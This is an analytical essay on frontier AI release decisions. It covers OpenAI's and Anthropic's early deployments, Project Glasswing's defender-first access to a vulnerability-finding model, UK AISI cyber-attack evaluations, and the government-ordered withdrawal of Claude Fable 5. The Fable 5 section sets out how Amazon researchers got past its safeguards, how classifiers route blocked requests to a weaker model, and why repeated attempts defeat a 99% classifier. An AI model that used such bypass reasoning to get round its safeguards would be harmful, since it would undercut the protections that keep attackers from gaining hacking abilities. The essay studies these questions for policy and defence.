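A later version, reposted by The Lowdown Blog (2024), says that Shaw "initially denied" the claims. By then, Microsoft had changed its account and acknowledged that Bing had run small tests that the board had not reviewed beforehand. The tests, it said, mixed in results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4.

In 2023 Microsoft told Semafor that it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, using "earlier models". Because the chatbot was older than GPT-4, complaints from Indian users about Sydney don't prove that they were talking to GPT-4. Microsoft's later admission is much better evidence and supports Kokotajlo on the main point, though the company described the tests as small. His claim that the board did nothing afterwards is based on what colleagues told him.

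Business Today (2025) reports that OpenAI's independent directors, who are separate from the joint safety board, learned of the Indian test informally. Windows Central, relaying a *Wall Street Journal* report, describes it as a major breach of confidence. Helen Toner, one of those directors, has said that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. If these accounts are right, the people with formal authority over OpenAI had no chance to delay either release.

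Sworn testimony about a different episode raises a similar concern. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, testified that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model that was due for safety review to skip the safety board (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*). She said she did not believe him. She was testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change from a non-profit to a for-profit company. A jury rejected the suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the case was not about whether the review had taken place.

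Testing time also shrank after GPT-4. In 2024, according to the Sun Journal, three people familiar with the work said that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressured to rush tests of GPT-4's successor, GPT-4o, to meet a May launch date. The company had invited staff to a launch party before testing began.

### Anthropic's early Claude and the price of waiting

Anthropic's decision about Claude is a clearer case of delay. The company trained the first version in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. In March 2023 it disclosed this and said it was now deploying Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Like OpenAI, Anthropic wanted to avoid adding to a race, but it held its model back until others had released comparable ones.

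*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Toner, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), treats this as a costly signal. It defines costly signals as statements or actions that expose the sender to political, reputational or financial harm if it backs down. Anyone can claim to care about safety, so outsiders learn little from the claim alone. Giving up revenue is more convincing, because a company that cared only about money would be unlikely to do it.

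They argue that by giving up early sales it could not recover later, Anthropic showed it was willing to avoid "frantic corner-cutting" of the kind that ChatGPT's release seemed to spur. They are less impressed with OpenAI's signal, the GPT-4 system card. Researchers welcomed the card, they write, but ChatGPT's launch four months earlier overshadowed it as evidence of the company's commitment to safety.

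Altman objected strongly. The *New York Times* reported in November 2023 that he had complained to Toner, then a director, that the paper seemed to criticise OpenAI's safety efforts while praising Anthropic's. He told colleagues that the paper could harm the company while the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating it, and that criticism from a director carried a lot of weight. Toner defended it as an academic paper. Altman's complaint about a director's duties was reasonable, but it did not address the argument about ChatGPT.

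In February 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman argued that successive releases give people and institutions time to adapt to AI, and that developers learn from them. On that view, holding a model back from the public has its own risks, because the eventual jump is larger. This argument justifies releasing models gradually, but it doesn't necessarily justify releasing ChatGPT while OpenAI was holding back GPT-4 partly to avoid a race.

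The dispute between Altman and Toner was part of the turmoil that November, when the board dismissed Altman and he returned within days. An independent review later concluded that the board had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development, according to an OpenAI statement quoted by Fortune (2024). The dismissal is therefore weak evidence about whether GPT-4 or ChatGPT came out too soon.

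The value of Anthropic's wait as evidence of good intentions depends partly on how easily another company could imitate it. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) lists "fakeability" among the things that can weaken a developer's signal of good intentions, along with changes in the signal's meaning over time and between audiences. A company whose model is unfinished or too expensive to run can call its wait a precaution, and has a reason to do so once such waits earn praise. Audiences may also see a real precaution as a stunt, as many did with GPT-2.

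Anthropic's case meets this test fairly well. The company had a working model and plausible customers, and ChatGPT's success soon showed how large the market was. But in the summer of 2022 Anthropic could not have known how much it was giving up, so its choice was less of a sacrifice than it looks in hindsight. Outsiders also learned of the delay only after it ended, too late for it to influence OpenAI's decision to launch ChatGPT.

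The decision also did not bind Anthropic. Critics say its leaders had given investors and staff the impression that it would release only second-best models. In March 2024 it launched Claude 3 Opus, which it presented as better than GPT-4 on most common tests.

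## Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026: access for defenders first

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had no plans to offer to the public. It was a general-purpose model, but it was unusually good at finding security flaws in software and working out how to exploit them. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model first to organisations that maintain widely used software, so that they could repair those flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

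OpenAI never had a good way to measure what its nine-month staged release of GPT-2 achieved. Glasswing is easier to judge because Anthropic publishes how many flaws its models find and how many are then fixed.

### Why Anthropic kept the model from the public

Many security flaws go unnoticed for years because few people have the skill to find them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the programme, claimed that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting them. If anyone could use such a model, attacks would become cheaper and need less expertise. A leaked Anthropic draft, quoted in Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, predicted a wave of models that would "far outpace the efforts of defenders".

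Anthropic also lacked safeguards that it trusted. Searching for a flaw to repair looks much like searching for one to attack, so a filter strict enough to stop attackers would block many defenders too. Anthropic planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous Claude Opus model and eventually to release models of Mythos Preview's class widely. It wrote in a 22 May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026) that no company, itself included, yet had safeguards strong enough for a wide release. Its next models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, followed in June.

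### Who got access, and on what terms

Anthropic named eleven launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model to search their own code and open-source code for flaws, and to test their systems by attacking them.

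Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a piece of text about the size of a short word). Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations and invited maintainers of open-source software to apply for access. Partners were to share what they learned as far as they could. Anthropic was to report publicly within 90 days, and it published its first results after 45 days.

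The partners deal with flaws in their own products themselves. For open-source software, Anthropic does much of the searching, and a flaw then passes through several hands:

1. A Claude model examines a project and lists possible flaws.
2. One of six security firms hired by Anthropic tries to reproduce each flaw and rates how serious it is.
3. Anthropic or the firm sends a private report to the maintainers, with a suggested repair where possible.
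4. The maintainers write a patch and release it.
5. Users install the patch.

Anthropic skips the outside check for some flaws, for example when maintainers ask for the raw findings. Whoever finds a flaw customarily publishes it 90 days later, or about 45 days after a patch if one is released before then. The deadline pushes maintainers to act, and the 45 days give users time to update.

Until then, Anthropic publishes only a hash of each finding, a short code computed from the full description. Anyone can later recompute the code to confirm that Anthropic has not changed the description. This shows that Anthropic had the finding when it said it did, but not that the flaw was serious.

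### The flaws Anthropic says the model found

Anthropic said in April that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave three examples that maintainers had already patched. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it. Another flaw, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. In Linux, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

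By late May, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, in an earlier version.

Mythos Preview rated 6,202 flaws in open-source software as serious. Outside firms, or occasionally Anthropic, examined 1,752 of them and confirmed 91% as real but only 62% as serious. The model was usually right that a flaw existed but often overstated its severity. VulnCheck, a security company, raises further questions about such counts, including whether an attacker could reach the faulty code and whether someone else had already found the flaw.

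The security writer Bruce Schneier was much more sceptical. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he called the programme a "fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws than other models. He also objected that Anthropic withheld the details and asked people to trust it. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold them, since publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. But withholding them would also prevent people from checking an exaggerated claim for months, so independent tests of the model matter more than usual.

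### The UK institute's test, and its limits

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, examined Mythos Preview in April 2026. It first gave the model standalone hacking puzzles. On the expert-level ones, which no model could solve before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

AISI then tested the model on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The attacker starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model was the first to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

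Ten attempts are too few to establish a success rate. If the attempts were independent, a standard 95% confidence interval for 3 successes out of 10 is about 7% to 65%. The average number of steps is better evidence that the model had improved, because it also includes progress from attempts that ended partway.

The network was also an easy target because AISI had built a path of weaknesses into it, nobody was defending it, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed on a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which represents industrial equipment. It got stuck in the network's ordinary computer systems, so AISI learned little about its ability to attack the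 equipment itself.

In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. A judgement that the first version was safe to release might not have held for the newer one, even though both had the same name.

AISI later built a network closer to a well-defended one, with up-to-date protections and no planted path. In December, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra had taken control of the network in every completed run. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is newer than Mythos Preview, had failed every time. The network still had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The results suggest that good protections could still stop a strong model in mid-2026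 but might not stop the best ones by the end of the year.

### How long the head start could last

Glasswing gave defenders a head start, which lasts until attackers can use a similar model without effective safeguards. Rival closed models shorten it only somewhat. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, but attackers using it had to get past OpenAI's safeguards. Open-weight models shorten the head start more, because attackers can remove their safeguards.

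Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones vary:

| Who estimated | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, a research organisation, May 2026 | General ability | About 4 months |
| AISI, using outside data | General ability | 4 to 8 months |
| CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre | General ability of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model | About 6 months |
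| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |

AISI's cyber figure comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which puts open-weight models 6 to 10 months behind the frontier for most of 2025. On narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. On simulated networks, it got about as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI warns that these results don't predict how soon open-weight models will match Mythos Preview, which was an unusually large jump.

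If the lag were the same for Mythos Preview, the head start would have ended between 7 August and 7 November 2026. Only flaws found early enough to pass through every stage by then would be closed in time. Suppose that checking and reporting a flaw takes 14 days, writing the patch another 14, and installing it 45. The 14 days for a patch is Anthropic's average for serious flaws, and the 45 days for installation is the time that disclosure custom allows users. The 14 days for checking is an assumption. The total is 73 days, so the last date on which defenders could find a flaw and still close it in time would be

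- 26 May, if the head start lasted four months (122 − 73 = 49 days after 7 April);
- 26 August, if it lasted seven months (214 − 73 = 141 days).

If the maintainers needed 90 days for the patch, the total would rise to 149 days. A four-month head start would then be too short even for a flaw found on the first day, and a seven-month one would be long enough only for flaws found by 11 June.

Anthropic's two-week average is probably too optimistic for this purpose. When it was published, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws the company had reported. The average could hardly include the unpatched flaws, so it mostly reflects the quick repairs.

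### How much defenders repaired

Maintainers also face many flaws at once. Coopersmith (2026) copied the company's May count to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November count.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
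| No known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over these 164 days, reports grew by about 21 a day and patches by about three. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need almost four years to fix the remaining 4,458 flaws, even if Anthropic sent them nothing new. The firms had also confirmed 6,009 flaws, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers after such a check. Claude models had listed nearly 38,000 possible flaws, most of which nobody had examined.

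The backlog is probably smaller than it looks. The counts cover all Claude models, including weaker ones, and flaws of every severity. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, so some will be false alarms, and maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that totals also fell between October and November because Anthropic removed duplicates. But a patch counts as soon as maintainers release it, even if few users have installed it.

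In May, Anthropic said the number of patches was low partly because most reports were less than 90 days old. By November, this no longer applied to the reports from May. Even if all 629 patches had been for those 1,596 flaws, about 60% of the flaws would still have had no known patch after more than five months, unless many were duplicates. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report more slowly because they could not keep up.

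Companies repairing their own code did much better. Mozilla fixed its 271 flaws within weeks, and Palo Alto Networks put more than five times as many patches as usual into one release. Business customers of Claude Security, a tool Anthropic sells, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7. These companies employ people to do this work and don't have to wait for someone outside the company to read a report.

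The programme's effect looks more modest when partners are compared with firms outside it. A post reproduced in Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* describes a paper on 13 companies in Glasswing. They disclosed about 120% more flaws when measured against 267 Chinese technology firms, which could not get the model, but only about 40% more when measured against 26 large firms from other countries. The smaller figure is probably closer to the programme's real effect, because those 26 firms are more like the partners. But Anthropic chose the partners, and the figures cover flaws disclosed, not flaws repaired.

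Meanwhile, open-weight models were catching up. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, with plans to publish its weights less than four months after the Glasswing announcement. AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model together. CAISI (2026) reports that it completed "The Last Ones" in 1 of 10 attempts but averaged 17 steps, close to Claude Opus 4.6 and well behind Mythos Preview. Kimi K3 also failed all 41 tasks that required turning a known flaw into an exploit that ran the attacker's own code, while the best models succeeded in 20 on average.

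By autumn the gap was harder to judge. In October, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 complex attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, but still behind the leading models. In November, Mediafax reported that an open-weight DeepSeek model had reached 73% of the goals in two simulated networks built by the testing company Vals, at $2 to $3 per attempt. An OpenAI model with restricted access reached 81%. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that in another test DeepSeek found 93% of the flaws planted in web applications, more than any other model tested, though the test did not include Mythos Preview.

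The head start therefore probably lasted more than four months for the hardest work, such as writing complete exploits. That was long enough for large companies to fix much of their own code, but too short to fix most of the flaws that Anthropic reported in open-source software. More people to check reports and write patches would have helped more than a better model for finding flaws, but donations came to only $4 million, compared with $100 million in credits for finding flaws.

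Anthropic has since decided to give maintainers less time before it publishes flaws. For reports made from 1 January 2027, it will aim to publish serious flaws after 30 days and others after 45, according to its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. It can grant 14 more days to maintainers who are making progress. A shorter deadline makes sense if attackers can soon find the same flaws, but it will not help volunteers who already have more reports than they can handle.

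### Who decided whose systems came first

Anthropic chose the partners on a sound basis. When Apple or the Linux Foundation repairs a flaw, everyone who uses the software benefits. Giving access to a hundred small companies instead would have protected far fewer people.

This argument is weaker where partners protected systems that only they use. At one partner bank, Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million, which was useful to that bank and its customer but not to other banks. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the launch partners, and its competitors had no comparable help at first. Anthropic may have chosen Amazon, Google and Microsoft as launch partners purely because their software matters so much, but all three are also business partners that sell access to Claude through their cloud services.

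Anthropic seems to have recognised the problem. In its April announcement, it suggested that an independent body bringing together companies and public organisations might eventually be the best place for such work.

In late April the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to widen access, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). The plan would have added about 70 companies, for a total of about 120. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* cites an unnamed official, quoted by Bloomberg, who gave the administration's reasons as security and a shortage of computing power.

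The security concern is reasonable. Suppose each organisation has a one-in-a-thousand chance (an invented number) of letting an outsider use its access in a given month. The chance that at least one does so that month is about 5% with 50 organisations and about 11% with 120. Without access, though, the 70 companies would have had to wait to look for flaws that attackers might soon find too.

Anthropic contradicted the government on computing power. "Compute is not a constraint", a spokesperson said in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), adding that the company was still discussing new participants with officials. Anthropic knows its own capacity best, though it had an interest in denying a shortage.

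The government may have been thinking of its own needs. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the White House was looking for a way to let federal agencies use Mythos Preview, although the government had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. The government and Anthropic had earlier fought over the company's refusal to give the military unconditional use of its software. If computing power was short, each additional company with access would have left less of it for the agencies.

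Because of the objection, European firms outside the first group had to wait longer for a decision made in Washington. All eleven launch partners were American, though many of the flaws they repaired were in software that Europeans also use. A European bank or power company could still search its own systems with the model only if Anthropic admitted it and the White House did not object.

The White House's refusal delayed the expansion by about five weeks, more than a quarter of a four-month head start. On 22 May Anthropic still reported about 50 partners and said it would work with the US and allied governments to add more. In early June it invited about 150 more organisations, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*, twice as many as in the plan the White House had opposed. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, says the new participants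 are in more than 15 countries.

In October Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into a larger programme with three levels of access. Security teams can now apply instead of waiting for an invitation, but Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

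## Claude Fable 5 in June 2026: a public release withdrawn on government orders

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its first model of Mythos Preview's class that anyone could use. Three days later, the US government forced the company to withdraw it. The White House had already slowed the spread of Mythos Preview by objecting to new partners. This time it used a legal order, which took away a model people were already using.

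| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order inviting developers to show the government powerful models before release |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 11 June | Amazon tells officials that its researchers have got past Fable 5's safeguards |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes export controls on both models, and Anthropic shuts them down for everyone |
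| 26 June | The department lets more than 100 US companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department withdraws the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 |

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. Fable 5 was meant for the public, so its safeguards had to keep users from using the hacking abilities that had led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview in April.

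Classifiers do much of this job. They are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for dangerous cyber work. When they block a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. With this safety margin, a jailbreak that gets only slightly past the classifiers should reach nothing dangerous. Anthropic also trained Fable 5 itself to refuse dangerous requests, and kept customers' data for 30 days to detect attacks and study how they worked.

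Anthropic defended the release in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). In the weeks before launch, its staff, the US government, the UK's AISI and private testers together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. Nobody found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic expected that somebody eventually would, and said that narrow jailbreaks existed for every safeguard in the industry. It aimed to make universal jailbreaks very hard to find and to catch successful attacks through monitoring. It argued that, with these protections, Fable 5 was about as risky as models already on sale.

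The government knew the launch was coming. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that, according to a source close to Anthropic, the company had notified officials several times and they had not objected. Two days later, in *They screwed us* (Axios, 2026), the company claimed "explicit approval". Approving a launch goes further than not objecting to it, and neither side has published a document showing which happened.

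### How an order about foreigners removed the model for everyone

Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon promptly told Anthropic, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call already scheduled about something else. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning.

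Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any "foreign person" access to either model anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He did not explicitly order a shutdown. The licence requirement also covered foreigners inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic, because US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner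 on American soil as a "deemed export" to that person's home country.

American citizens and permanent residents could in theory have kept using the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to identify them. A website can estimate a visitor's location from their internet connection, but it can't determine their citizenship or residency status that way. Many people also reached the model through other companies' software, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned those companies that they might have to control access by their own foreign staff. The order took effect immediately, which left no time to build checks on users' status.

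According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Amodei phoned Lutnick that night after realising that the letter effectively meant taking the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If so, Lutnick used a rule about foreigners to take the models away from Americans as well.

### The government's case, and what it has not published

Officials could cite Anthropic's own warning in April that a model with these abilities was too dangerous for general release. Only safeguards blocked those abilities in Fable 5. David Sacks, a presidential adviser and formerly the administration's AI czar, argued that a bypass letting people operate a cyberweapon is clearly serious. By his account, reported in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), officials asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, Amodei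 refused, and the government then acted "reluctantly".

The reporting supports part of this. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) says Politico also reported that Amodei resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. The two sides disagree about whether he also refused to fix the fault. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic's first position was "no, we're not going to do anything", but a source close to Anthropic said the company had not refused to resolve the issue. If Anthropic did dismiss the report of the fault at first, officials had some reason to doubt that it would respond quickly to a more serious one.

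Officials also complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the executive order of 2 June. This complaint is less convincing, because the order set up a voluntary review and agencies had not yet published its procedures. One official complained that Anthropic released the model knowing a jailbreak could happen. That complaint is weaker still, because Anthropic had disclosed the risk at launch and the government had helped test the safeguards.

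The government was also worried about China. The White House said that a couple of weeks earlier, the government had threatened export controls after learning that a foreign entity with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. The source close to Anthropic described the entity as a global telecom company and said Anthropic had cut off its access without any such threat. Semafor then reported, citing one source, that suspected access by a China-linked group was part of the reason for the June order. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak.

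The scope of the order gives Semafor's account some support. The order also took Mythos 5 from vetted partners, who already had the same model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards. Concern about who those partners were, or whom they employed, would explain this, but the discovery of a way past Fable 5's safeguards would not.

The government has released no test results to support its order, no copy of Amazon's report and no evidence of Chinese access, and it has not said how serious a jailbreak must be before it will act. Lutnick gave no reason in his letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call, S&P Global (2026) reports. For the technical work, he pointed to CAISI, which is also part of the department. Anthropic has explained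 itself in much more detail, but it had a commercial interest in getting the model back on sale, and outsiders mostly have to trust its description of what Amazon found.

### Whether a narrow jailbreak should be enough

Anthropic's main defence was that Amazon's technique gave attackers nothing they could not already get elsewhere. It says the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix any flaws. When Anthropic gave other models the same task, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the small and much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same exploit code.

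Some outsiders agreed. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders ask every day. A group of cybersecurity experts later wrote to the administration that other leading models had the same issue.

But Anthropic's first account, on 12 June, was incomplete. It described only the discovery of minor, previously known flaws. Anthropic did not mention the exploit code until 30 June, when it called the behaviour "routine defensive cybersecurity work". Yet Anthropic's later description of its safeguards lists writing exploits among the activities that Fable 5 should block. The safeguards had therefore let through code they were probably meant to stop, even if any cheap model could have written it.

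Anthropic's comparison shows that the answers Amazon obtained were harmless, but it doesn't show what else the same technique could obtain, which may have worried officials more. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos-class models. To check this convincingly, a tester could apply Amazon's technique to Fable 5 and count how many attacks it completes from a set that Mythos 5 can carry out and no public model can. A result near zero would have supported Anthropic, and a substantial number would have justified at least a suspension. Neither Anthropic nor the government has published figures from such a test.

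Anthropic warned that if every narrow jailbreak justified a recall, developers would have to stop releasing new models. That follows if Anthropic is right that every existing model would fail this standard. But officials seem to have had a narrower rule in mind. One told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass Mythos's level. Any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration.

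This is a reasonable distinction, because the same weakness in a model's safeguards matters more when the model is more dangerous. But it has serious problems as a rule for other developers. Officials have not said how to measure the Mythos level, so a company cannot know in advance whether its model is above it. Other leading developers were likely to reach that level within months. Each would then risk a recall over a kind of fault that, as far as anyone knows, no developer can eliminate.

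Such a rule could also discourage testing. Amazon's researchers did what outside testers are supposed to do, and the model was withdrawn within two days of the call. A developer that expects the same outcome will hesitate to let outsiders examine its safeguards, and a competitor will have a reason to report minor faults to the White House rather than to the developer.

To give companies and governments a common measure, Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It sorts jailbreaks into five levels, from 0 to 4, using four questions:

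- How much does the jailbreak add to what an attacker can already do?
- How many kinds of attack does it work for?
- How much effort does it take to turn it into a real attack?
- How easily can an attacker find out about it?

If the answer to the first question is "nothing", the jailbreak scores 0 whatever the other answers are. The same jailbreak can therefore become less serious as other tools improve. Anthropic gives the example of a model tricked into finding Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. Just before the flaw became public, this jailbreak would have been a severe failure. It would score 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

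On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would probably also score 0. Anthropic proposed the scale, and it benefits if the fault that led to its model's withdrawal scores low. Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools is still the right place to start, as long as somebody other than the developer does the scoring.

There were also remedies short of a total shutdown. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) calls for proportionate responses between those two extremes. Fable 5 already passed blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so Anthropic could perhaps have sent all coding requests to Opus 4.8 until it had repaired the classifiers. Programmers would have temporarily lost the better model, but it would have stayed available for other uses.

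### What changed before the models came back

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington after the shutdown. A US official told Axios that the company wanted to show it had already solved the problem, but that CAISI and the National Security Agency did not consider its first changes good enough. Anthropic made more changes, and the heads of various agencies gradually approved them.

Mythos 5 returned first, even though it had fewer safeguards than Fable 5. In a letter of 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of organisations and their foreign employees from the licence requirement, and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). All the organisations were American. The European Union had lost its access days after Anthropic offered it, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest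 U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Foreign partners were still waiting for access to Mythos 5 when Fable 5 returned to the public.

The main technical change to Fable 5 was a new classifier trained to recognise Amazon's technique. Anthropic says it blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, and that the rare answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

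Even a 99% success rate does not stop somebody who keeps trying. If the classifier stopped exactly 99% of attempts and each attempt were independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeded would be

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63,

or 63%. In practice, repeated attempts tend to fail for the same reason, and an account that makes 100 of them should attract attention. The classifier therefore depends on the monitoring behind it, as Anthropic's strategy of several layers assumes.

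The new classifier met Sacks's public demand to fix this jailbreak, but it did little about the broader fear that another jailbreak might expose the model's full hacking abilities. When Anthropic put Fable 5 back on sale, it repeated that it was probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. Its published commitments also do not mention the Chinese access that had worried the White House.

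Accounts of the government's testing are hard to reconcile. Anthropic writes that CAISI researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The old ones could have been strong in general but still failed against Amazon's technique, which would explain why officials wanted more. But *The Once And Future Fable #5*, by thezvi, quotes Dean Ball, a commentator on AI policy, as saying that CAISI had been under a stop-work order for most of the dispute. If he is right, it is unclear how much testing the centre could do.

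Anthropic's other promises may matter more than the classifier because they apply to future models. It agreed to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to report significant jailbreaks quickly, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. It also set up a team to watch around the clock for reports of serious jailbreaks. The government gained much closer cooperation from Anthropic, but it could have asked for most of this without shutting down a product for almost three weeks.

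### The legal basis and the challenges to it

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS privately tell one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement applies at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally needs. BIS had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but lawyers know of no earlier case of the United States using export controls to restrict access to a particular frontier model.

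Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

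Both grounds hold only if letting someone use the model counts as exporting it. But in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS advised that using cloud software remotely is not an export if the user receives no underlying technology or source code. Fable 5's users receive its answers but not its weights. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

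The department could reply that answers can transfer a model's abilities. In distillation, a developer trains one model on huge numbers of answers from another, and Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this is enough, because the rule on deemed exports expressly excludes compiled code, the version of a program that computers run, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

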